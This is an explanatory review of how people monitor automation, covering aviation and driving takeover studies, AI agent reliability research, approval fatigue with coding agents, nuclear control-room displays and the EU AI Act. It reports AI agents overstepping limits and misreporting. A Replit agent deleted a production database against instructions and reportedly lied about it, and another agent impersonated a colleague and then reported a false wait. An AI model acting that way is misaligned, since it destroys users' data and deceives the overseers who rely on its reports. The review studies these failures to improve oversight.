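| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design misleads the operator | The automation enters an unexpected mode (Asiana 214) |
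| Human or organisational slip or misconception | People misuse or misunderstand the automation | The crew switches it off by accident (Eastern 401) |

Skraaning and Jamieson report that Kanaan and Donmez used these categories, which overlap, to sort 93 failures from experiments on automated driving. Of these, 82 involved automation entering an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two studies used systemic failures, which include the hidden compensation that surprised the China Airlines crew. The experiments therefore provide the least evidence on some of the failures that operators find hardest to see. The icing experiment by van den Eijkel and colleagues is a useful exception.

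Most experiments also make failures random. Shayne Loft, another contributor to the 2024 debate, admitted that in most studies, including his own, participants can learn only how often the automation fails. Operators in aviation and defence can also learn when it is likely to fail, and watch more closely then. Experiments with random failures therefore probably underestimate how well experienced operators can monitor automation, at least in familiar conditions.

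People's beliefs about their teammate can also change how they respond to failures. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes a simulation in which two people worked with a supposedly autonomous teammate, played by a human, to photograph targets from a drone. When part of a display failed, the two people shared the missing information and worked around the problem. When the teammate misunderstood them, they could only repeat the request until it complied, and they often gave up and lost the photograph. Some assumed that they were at fault because the artificial intelligence should know the job better than they did, and an operator who believes this may clearly see the system make an error without treating it as one.

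Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that a taxonomy will help. She warns that labels such as "automation failure" and "human performance challenges" direct blame towards the technology or the operator and away from the organisation that put them together. The Tempe crash illustrates her concern. She still thinks a list of known failures could help people who test new systems, and this may be its main value.

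### Takeover times and the slowest responses

Researchers often report the average time people take to respond to a failure, but individual times usually vary widely. In a 1997 study reviewed by Gawron, Beringer and Harris measured how long 24 pilots, with 290 to 10,000 flight hours, took to first respond to malfunctions in a simulator or to recognise them.

| Malfunction | Fastest pilot | Slowest pilot |
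|---|---|---|
| Nose drifts by 0.2 degrees a second | 0.33 seconds | 73.7 seconds |
| Attitude indicator drifts slowly | 12.7 seconds | 263 seconds |
| Nose pitches down uncontrollably | 3.6 seconds | 15.8 seconds |
| Aircraft rolls at 12 to 15 degrees a second | 1.09 seconds | 4.88 seconds |

Pilots responded faster to the more obvious malfunctions, but even then the slowest pilot took more than four times as long as the fastest. In the roll failure, the fastest pilot would have faced a bank of about 15 degrees and the slowest a bank of roughly 60 to 70 degrees if the roll continued at the same rate, so the average response time would describe neither situation. The pilot with the fastest time in the first row was probably reacting to something other than the malfunction, because the nose had moved less than a tenth of a degree after a third of a second.

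The same reasoning applies to drivers. Suppose a car asks its driver to take over when it is 8 seconds from an obstacle, and engineers are comparing two warning designs. The response times below are invented, but they follow a lognormal distribution, in which most responses are fairly quick and a few are very slow.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Median takeover time | 3.0 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
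| Mean takeover time | 3.1 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Time that the slowest 1% exceed | 6.0 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Drivers too late, out of 10,000 | 5 | 483 |

The means are almost the same, and the typical driver is quicker with design B, but nearly 100 times as many drivers take over too late with B. Making every driver half a second faster with B would bring its mean below A's, but about 400 in 10,000 would still be late. When 8 seconds are available, a driver gains nothing by taking over in 2 seconds instead of 3. A better warning or more time would save lives by helping the slowest drivers, because they are the ones who crash.

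Averages can also leave out the worst cases, because a person who never responds has no response time. In the autopilot study by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots missed 39 failures, so there were no detection times for those failures. The drivers in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes made no recorded attempt to brake or steer, so an average would have left them out too. A useful takeover study has to count such people as late and report what share of all participants took control within the time available. It also needs many participants, because if one driver in 100 is dangerously slow, a study of 40 drivers has a 67% chance of including no such driver.

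## AI agents that succeed on one run and fail on the next

In most of the monitoring experiments, the researchers chose when the automation would fail. AI agents fail less predictably, and the same agent may complete a task on one run and fail at it on the next. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task with software tools, such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code. The model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for a hundred steps or more. The operator is usually the person who gave the agent the task, so they have to supervise it while doing their own work.

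### How one early mistake spreads

Each step an agent takes depends on the results of earlier steps. If an agent booking a flight misreads the date, it will search for the wrong day, compare the wrong prices and buy the wrong ticket, even if it makes no further mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects an error will complete about 90% of 10-step tasks but only about 37% of 100-step tasks.

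Real agents sometimes correct themselves, but they miss many chances to do so. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on this evidence in only 7. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that still relied on the same false belief.

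One agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

A language model did the tracing, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how well it agrees with human annotators. They looked only at failed runs, so their figures can't show how often agents catch an error and go on to succeed. But a simple text search, which doesn't depend on the model's judgment, found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. An operator who saw only that answer would not have known that the system had crashed.

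### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Developers usually report an agent's accuracy, the share of test tasks it completes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured what accuracy leaves out. They tested 15 models:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.5
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
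- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

The models attempted two standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers measured it |
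|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs are similar each time | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when conditions change | Reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and altered data formats |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | A language model checks the record of each run |

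Robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when someone rewords its instructions scores 0.9.

Where they could, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words. Small differences between runs remained, for example because the load on a server can change how its calculations round off. Agents in ordinary use may therefore be less consistent than those in the study.

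### Two agents with the same accuracy

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

T is the number of tasks and p is the agent's success rate on each one. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose two agents each have 80% accuracy on ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same eight and fails the other two. Agent B solves every task 80% of the time, so each of its tasks scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

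| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance that a task solved once is solved again next time | 100% | 80% |
| Share of tasks solved in all of three runs | 80% | 51% |
| Share of tasks solved at least once in three runs | 80% | 99% |
| Tasks the operator needs to check | The same 2 | All 10 |

The operator of agent A can try each task once, take over the two that fail and leave the rest to the agent. The operator of agent B learns much less from a trial. Even after three successes in a row on any of the ten tasks, the next attempt still has a one-in-five chance of failing.

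Agent B is the better choice when the operator can easily recognise a correct result, because he can run it until it succeeds. Consistency alone also doesn't make an agent good, since an agent that fails every task every time has a consistency score of 1.

Running each task five times somewhat inflates the scores of inconsistent agents. By chance, agent B will succeed on all five runs of some tasks, and those tasks will score 1. Its measured score would average about 0.49, and an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

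### What the 15 models did

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

The way the overall score is calculated explains some of this. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Two of the three robustness measures, which together make up two ninths of the score, were already close to their maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise. Outcome consistency, which probably matters most to an operator, makes up only one ninth. The separate results are therefore more useful than the overall trend.

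Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and the newest were not reliably more consistent on both sets of tasks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. A weak model can also score well on consistency by failing the same tasks every time.

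Most agents coped well with simulated tool failures and changed data formats. Their response to reworded instructions varied much more, and on GAIA the rewording sharply reduced several models' accuracy. Operators would find this brittleness hard to anticipate because both versions of a request mean the same thing to them. The effect was smaller on τ-bench, perhaps because a customer service agent has only a few actions to choose from, while an agent that misreads a question on the open web can take completely different steps.

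Predictability has two parts. Calibration means an agent succeeds about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Discrimination means it reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help the operator decide which results to check.

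Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, although all the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence barely helped identify failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Operators can therefore trust an agent's average confidence more than before, but they still often can't tell which results to doubt.

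Recent models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, and serious violations were rare. The researchers kept safety out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does great damage the rest of the time.

The study used only two sets of tasks, with one arrangement of tools and instructions for each, and a different arrangement could change the results. The newest model it tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, dates from May 2026, so the findings don't cover later models such as Claude Opus 5.

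### Will better models or repeated runs solve it?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that rising capability should eventually remove inconsistency between runs, since a model that never fails is perfectly consistent. They consider this irrelevant for now because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

The formula supports the objection more than they acknowledge. An agent with average accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so very accurate agents must be consistent by this measure.

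An agent with a high score can still have failures that are hard to catch. If it handles 1,000 tasks a day with 99% accuracy, it fails about ten times a day, and if the failures are random, the operator has to find them among 990 successes. The experiments on monitoring suggest that people are poor at catching failures that rare. Greater capability therefore reduces the harm from failures but can also make each one harder to catch.

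Another proposed solution is to run the agent several times and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a customer qualifies for a refund.

| Agent | Accuracy with one run | Accuracy with a majority of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always right on the same 8 questions in 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Right 80% of the time on every question | 80% | 94% |
| Always right on 6 questions, right half the time on the other 4 | 80% | 80% |

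Repetition corrects errors only if the agent is right more often than not on that question. It doesn't help with the first agent, but it can still help with the third. That agent's five answers to each of the four questions where it is guessing will disagree about 94% of the time, so the operator can see which ones to check.

Using several agents instead of several runs has a similar limit. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. This is a common-mode failure, like that of the two NATS computers that ran the same software.

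Running an agent repeatedly also costs money, and it is unsafe if every run has real effects. A company can't issue a refund five times to see whether the agent is consistent. It can ask the agent for five proposals and issue the refund only if they agree, but this becomes harder when each step depends on the result of the one before.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live production database, which holds an organisation's working data. According to press reports cited by Rabanser and colleagues, this happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software, and despite explicit instructions. In its messages, the agent called the deletion a catastrophic error in judgment, and Replit's chief executive apologised. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites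 a report that the agent also lied about what it had done.

An agent's explanation of its own error is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account without reliable access to what led to the error. An operator investigating the error should therefore rely on the log of commands rather than the agent's summary.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their safety and robustness tests could have revealed the danger before release. The tests might well have shown that the agent was capable of destructive actions, or that it ignored the prohibition when someone phrased it differently. But they would probably have missed a rare failure. If an agent deletes a database once in 1,000 runs, there is an 88% chance that no deletion will occur in a test with 26 tasks and five runs of each.

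A more dependable protection is to make the action impossible. An instruction not to delete the database is only text that the model takes into account when it chooses its next action. If the agent's account has no permission to delete production data, the agent can't delete it, however the model interprets the instruction. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while giving the agent no more authority than untrusted software. However, an agent with fewer permissions has to ask a person for help more often.

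### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which is about the company's coding agent, describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This doesn't prove that they are careless. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a user who examined every request and rejected only the harmful ones would approve 99.9%. To measure carelessness, researchers would need to know how many of the harmful requests users approve.

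*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make the prompts go away. The sample is very small, but *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

Even an attentive user may be unable to judge an agent's request for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions. These reports show how approval fails but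 not how often, because people don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

One remedy is a sandbox, an area where the agent can work freely without affecting anything outside it. Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A user who would have seen 200 prompts would see 32, and could give each one about six times as much attention. But a sandbox protects only what its settings cover, and an agent that needs the internet or a company database has to reach outside it.

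Anthropic has also made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode, Claude Code proceeds without asking the user about each action. The company says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. That is plausible if users mostly approve actions out of habit, but Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits when agents run for longer. Independent tests would be more convincing, especially if they included rare and destructive actions.

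### What experienced users do

Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its agents found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users, Blockchain News reported.

These users seem to have changed how they supervise. Someone who must approve each action can intervene by refusing permission, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. The higher rate of interruption is some evidence against simple automation complacency, but it doesn't show how many errors these users missed. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since people who dislike supervising agents probably stop before their 750th session. Manual approval was also the default, according to Anthropic's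 text reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so part of the change may be users adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

People who check an AI agent's work more do not necessarily catch more defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often did not run the one check that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some tasks than on others. An organisation that measures oversight by counting checks or asking people how confident they feel would have missed the problem.

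Better displays may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The speed helps someone who has many results to review, but greater confidence without greater accuracy could do harm, because people may stop checking too soon.

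### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, so the user gets tired and starts to approve them without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues expect that, over a longer period, the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in process operators will affect many more people.

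They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of good work when they train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve reports that sound confident and are easy to skim, training will favour agents that write such reports, and users will then have even less reason to look closely.

The evidence is better for fatigue than for the rest of the argument. For lasting loss of ability, Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of other uses of AI, developers' descriptions of their own experience, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay differs from supervising an agent, and a change in brain connectivity doesn't show that someone would miss more errors. A stronger test would follow agent supervisors for a year and measure how many planted errors they catch at the beginning and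 end. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

Some critics expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works. They also point out that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. This is a good reason not to rely on adaptation alone, although the data on interruptions suggest that some users adapt.

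Proposed remedies include having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and requiring breaks and regular practice without AI. Another is to avoid choosing reviewers who benefit when the work is approved, though this is hard when the user is also the overseer.

Another proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's work. Suppose a manager plants 20 errors and the reviewer catches 12, along with 30 genuine ones. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the genuine ones, the reviewer is catching about 60%, so there were probably about 50 genuine errors and 20 got through. The organisation can then estimate how many errors it is missing, which it cannot do from approval rates. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

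### How much work people must review

An organisation can limit fatigue by asking people to review only part of an agent's work. In *READY or Not*, a study from the AI company Scale AI, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how large that part must be. They had 16 agent systems audit 750 cases from patient records to answer questions such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and a review policy determined which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician.

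GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people needed to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Choosing GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would therefore mean 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits. Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews probably because its confidence was a better guide to which verdicts were wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability, called discrimination, had improved unevenly.

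A simple formula shows what determines the amount of review:

$$r = \frac{R - A}{h - a}$$

Here r is the share of cases that people review, R is the target accuracy, A is the agent's overall accuracy, h is how often reviewers reach the right answer, and a is the agent's accuracy on the cases they review. The table uses an agent with 72.5% accuracy and a target of 76%.

| How often reviewers are right | Review needed if cases are chosen at random | Review needed if the agent is right on only half the chosen cases |
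|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | 7% |
| 85% | 28% | 10% |
| 80% | 47% | 12% |

The study's shares are larger than most of these, partly because Chatrath and colleagues required statistical evidence from separate cases that the system would meet its 76% target, so it had to score somewhat above 76%. The target is also low for medical work, since it allows almost one audit in four to be wrong.

Reviewers' accuracy matters most when the agent's confidence is a poor guide. If cases are chosen for review at random, a drop in reviewers' accuracy from 85% to 80% raises the share of cases they must review from 28% to 47%. If fatigue caused the drop, the extra reviews will probably lower their accuracy further.

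## Nuclear control rooms: showing operators that digital controls are degrading

A person supervising an AI agent often can't tell which of its results to doubt, and operators in a nuclear control room can have the same difficulty with a gauge. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has detailed guidance on what control room displays should show. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (NUREG/CR-7264, December 2025) contains the evidence behind that guidance.

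Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory drafted the guidance in 2010. In July 2020, the NRC added a revised version to NUREG-0700, the handbook its staff use to review control-room displays. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) report in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* that the handbook has since reached a fourth revision.

The NRC uses "degraded" to cover everything from a minor loss of function to complete failure. Such problems are fairly common. By one count, digital controls were involved in 385 of the events that American plants reported over five years from 1994, about 8% of the total.

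### A changed reading or a changed plant

A nuclear operator sees very little of the plant directly. Sensors measure it, software processes the measurements, and screens display the results. When a reading changes, either the plant has changed or something between the plant and the screen has failed. Morrow and Hughes Green point out that operators used to pick up other cues, such as vibration and sound, and that in advanced reactors they will depend entirely on the displays. Yet O'Hara and Higgins (2020) argue in *Adaptive Automation* that dealing with degraded automation is one of the main reasons for keeping people in the control room.

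Suppose the display shows the water level falling in the pressuriser, the vessel that controls the pressure of a reactor's cooling water. The reactor may be losing water, or the level sensor may have failed. If an operator adds water and the reading doesn't change, he may suspect a broken pump when the level is rising and the sensor is stuck. A sensor stuck at a normal value can also hide a leak.

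The problem gets harder when software calculates some of the readings from others. Take a tank with sensors for the water level and the outflow but none for the inflow. The software can calculate the inflow:

$$\text{inflow} = \text{outflow} + \text{tank area} \times \text{rate at which the level rises}$$

Suppose the tank has an area of 2 square metres, and 100 litres a minute flow in and out. The level sensor starts to drift upward by 5 mm a minute. The software counts this as an extra 10 litres a minute and displays an inflow of 110. The readings agree, so the operator has no reason to doubt them. If he cuts the real inflow to 90, the displayed level holds steady while the tank slowly empties. With a separate inflow sensor, he would have seen the displayed level rising while the inflow equalled the outflow, and could have suspected the level sensor.

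The NRC describes an experiment in which Reising and Sanderson tested this with 44 college students and a simulated pasteuriser. Half the students used a conventional piping diagram. The other half used a graphical display that showed relationships between readings, for example by drawing a line between inflow and outflow that tilted when the two differed. In each half, 11 students had a full set of sensors and 11 had the minimum set, with software calculating the remaining readings. The researchers introduced faults in either the process or the sensors and asked the students to diagnose them.

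Students did best with the graphical display when it had full sensors and worst with it when it had minimum sensors, so the display was brittle. Only the best group diagnosed more than half the faults correctly. An earlier study for the NRC found a more visible version of the problem. In a display that combined 35 sensors into one curve, a single failed sensor distorted the whole shape, while the same failure on conventional gauges left 34 usable readings.

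Results from students with little training are a poor guide to how often professional operators would be misled. But a professional with only two sensors would have the same trouble distinguishing a drifting sensor from a filling tank, because the same arithmetic applies.

### Twenty-two ways for one controller to degrade

The most detailed part of the NRC report analyzes a digital feedwater control system at an operating plant. In this type of reactor, a steam generator uses the reactor's heat to boil a separate supply of water, and the feedwater system replaces the water that leaves as steam. If the water level in the steam generator gets too high or too low, the reactor shuts down automatically, which engineers call a trip.

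A main computer calculates how far to open the feedwater valve and sends the command to a controller, which passes it to the valve. A backup computer runs identical software. If the controller fails, a standby controller can hold the valve in position until an operator takes over. Operators have a small panel for each controller, a screen for each computer, and a plant computer that records messages.

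Engineers had already listed the ways the controller's signals could fail. The researchers took 22 of these, assumed the plant was at full power under automatic control, and traced the effect of each failure on the displays and the operator. The table groups failures with similar effects.

| What fails | What the system does | What the displays show | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
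| The controller's water-level reading drops to zero | Carries on, because it uses this reading only for display | A false low level, with no message | Check other level readings and avoid adding water |
| The main computer's command reads as zero | Sends the zero to the valve at first, then the standby controller takes over in manual | Messages about a deviation and a failed controller | Control the valve by hand from the standby controller |
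| The controller's command to the valve drops to zero | The valve starts to close, then the standby controller returns it to its last position | Message that the controller has failed | Control the valve by hand from the standby controller |
| The controller loses power | The standby controller takes over in manual at the last position | A dead panel and a message that the controller has failed | Control the valve by hand from the standby controller |
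| The main computer gets a false signal that the controller is in manual | The computer stops controlling and copies the controller's output back to it | "Transfer inhibit" message | Control the valve by hand from the main controller |
| Both computers get a false signal that the main one has failed | The main computer stops controlling and copies in the same way | Message that the main computer has failed | Control the valve by hand from the main controller |
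| The controller gets a false signal that the main computer has failed (2 conditions) | The backup computer takes over | Message that the main computer has failed | Nothing immediately |
| A false signal indicates that the backup computer has failed (3 conditions) | Carries on | Message that the backup computer has failed | Nothing immediately |
| The backup computer's command reads as zero, the backup gets a false "manual" signal, or the target level drops to zero (3 conditions) | Carries on, using a built-in target level if necessary | A message in each case | Nothing immediately |
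| A status signal sticks at its normal value (8 conditions) | Carries on | Nothing | Nothing, because there is no sign of a fault |

Five of the 22 conditions end automatic control of the valve, and none of the five sets off an alarm. The messages appear on a panel or screen, where somebody has to look for them. The computers' own screens also go blank after about ten minutes without input, though a deviation alarm brings the display back.

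In two of the five, the main computer and the controller copy each other's output, so the valve in effect stays where it is. At steady power the water level would hardly move at first. If steam demand later changed, the level would begin to drift, and the operator would see a level problem some time after the fault that caused it. If nobody took over, the reactor could trip.

The eight silent conditions do no harm on their own, but they can disable a protection that the plant may need later. If the signal that reports the main computer's health is stuck at "healthy" and the computer then fails, the controller may go on following it. Regular testing limits this danger. The average share of time for which such a fault lies hidden is roughly

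$$U \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

where λ is how often the fault occurs and T is the time between tests. If a signal sticks once in 50 years and staff test it every two years, it will be stuck about 2% of the time. Monthly tests would cut that to less than 0.1%.

Even when a condition produces a message, the message may be misleading. In six of these conditions, the message reports that a computer has failed when the computer is working and only the signal about it is wrong. An operator would usually need maintenance staff to find the real fault.

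This was an analysis on paper, and nobody tested how operators would respond. It considered one failure at a time, and the signals it examined dropped to zero or stuck in one state, so it did not cover slow drift, which is harder to spot. The counts show where the displays were weak, but because the analysis didn't estimate how likely each condition was, they can't be used to predict how often operators would be misled. The researchers thought the false level reading would probably not cause a trip, because operators could check it against others. The method is still valuable because engineers' failure analyses usually cover only the equipment and leave out what the operator would see.

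### A safety signal that would not reset

At 5:52 p.m. on 29 June 2007, a faulty diode in the protection system at Unit 2 of the North Anna plant in Virginia set off a false demand for safety injection, which pumps emergency water into the reactor's cooling system. The feedwater pumps tripped. A minute later, following their emergency procedure, the operators started both sets of safety equipment, trains A and B. They worked out that the signal was false, but when they tried to reset the system at 6:00 p.m., only train A responded. The faulty diode had lowered the voltage in train B, and that train's relays stayed on.

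The operators did not know why train B would not reset, and they had no procedure for a signal they could not cancel from the control room. They could not close some valves remotely and had to send people to move them by hand. A relief valve opened and closed about 50 times, and 2,800 gallons of reactor coolant ended up in the basement of the containment building. An emergency diesel generator ran for two hours with nothing to power. Technicians used a troubleshooting sheet that left the safety logic wrongly configured, but staff caught the error during the recovery. The plant reached cold shutdown at 8:39 the next morning.

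The NRC concludes that operators would have acted much sooner if an indication had shown that the logic had not reset. This seems only partly right, because by the NRC's own timeline, operators knew eight minutes into the event that train B wouldn't reset. Like the engineers at NATS, they noticed the failure quickly but could not diagnose it. An indication of the low voltage, or a procedure for a signal that would not reset, would probably have helped them more.

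### What the guidelines require

NUREG-0700 contains 16 guidelines on degraded conditions. They are not legal requirements, and NRC reviewers can accept a design that departs from them. Each guideline cites its source documents, but the NRC does not grade the evidence, and most of the sources mix research, operating experience and expert judgement. The table restates in plain terms the main guidelines and one recommendation from the feedwater analysis.

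| Requirement | Example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Mark doubtful data | Label each value as valid, invalid or unchecked | Expert judgement and plant events |
| Show where a value comes from | Distinguish a measured inflow from a calculated one | Experiments on the problem, judgement on the remedy |
| Show which control mode is active | Sound an alarm when the valve goes from automatic to manual | The feedwater analysis |
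| Warn before automatic control is lost | Report a lost backup or an overloaded power supply | Plant events and expert judgement |
| Let operators verify readings independently | Give access to each sensor's own reading, and to a self-test that doesn't disturb the plant | A small simulator study of crews, judgement on the display |
| Show that the display is working | Include a running clock, which stops if the screen freezes | Expert judgement dating from 1981 |
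| Provide a fallback and instructions for using it | Direct the operator to the procedure for manual control | Mostly expert judgement |

The experiments have mostly established the problems and seldom tested remedies. Reising and Sanderson, for example, showed that calculated values make sensor faults harder to diagnose. They tested extra sensors as a solution, but not a label saying "calculated". The label would be worth testing because labels are much cheaper than sensors.

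To mark doubtful data, software must first detect it. The simplest checks are whether a reading is physically possible and whether it is consistent with readings from similar sensors, as when the A330's computers compared their three airspeed readings.

A stronger check uses the laws of physics. The heat carried away from a reactor depends on the flow of coolant and how much its temperature rises:

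$$\text{power} = \text{flow} \times \text{heat capacity} \times \text{temperature rise}$$

Multiplying a flow of 16,000 kg per second by a heat capacity of 5.5 kJ per kg per degree and a temperature rise of 34 degrees gives an expected power of about 3,000 megawatts. If the flow reading drifts down to 12,000 while the other readings stay the same, the calculated power falls to about 2,240 megawatts. The mismatch with the power reading shows that at least one reading is wrong, but not which one. The software should then mark the group as doubtful and let the operator examine the individual sensors.

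Professional crews already compare instruments to identify bad readings. In a study at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, two crews each worked through five simulated accidents, four of which included missing or false readings. The crews detected the bad readings in most cases. Usually someone told the whole crew about a suspect reading, and they compared it with other instruments. Sometimes they opened a valve that should have changed the reading and saw that it stayed the same. When they missed a bad reading, they were busy with another part of the accident or with the details of a procedure. Two crews are too few for statistical analysis, but the result supports giving operators quick access to independent readings, since busy people will skip a check that takes several screens.

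Two plant events support the requirements for warnings and working displays. In November 2007, a power supply for the feedwater controls at the Perry plant could no longer carry its full load, although its status light indicated normal operation. When the second supply failed, the feedwater pumps tripped and the reactor shut down. A useful light would have shown whether the supply could carry its full load, not just that it was on. In the other event, the control room's alarm panel locked up and stopped showing new alarms. The crew took more than an hour to notice, and an operator found out only because an alarm appeared on a separate printer. The stall warning on flight 447 had a similar weakness, because the crew could not tell whether its silence meant that the aircraft was safe.

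### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law deals with the same problem in much more general terms. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. (A feedwater controller that only follows rules written by engineers would probably not count as AI under the Act.) The company that provides such a system must enable the people who oversee it to do five things:

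- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates.

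Article 14 specifies what an overseer must be able to do, while the NRC guidelines specify what the display should show. In the feedwater system, for example, a message that automatic control has ended appears on a screen, but no alarm sounds. The NRC's analysis identifies this as a weakness and calls for an alarm. Under Article 14, a company could argue that the message already enables the operator to detect the anomaly, because the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". An operator could equally argue that the message doesn't enable detection if nobody sees it.

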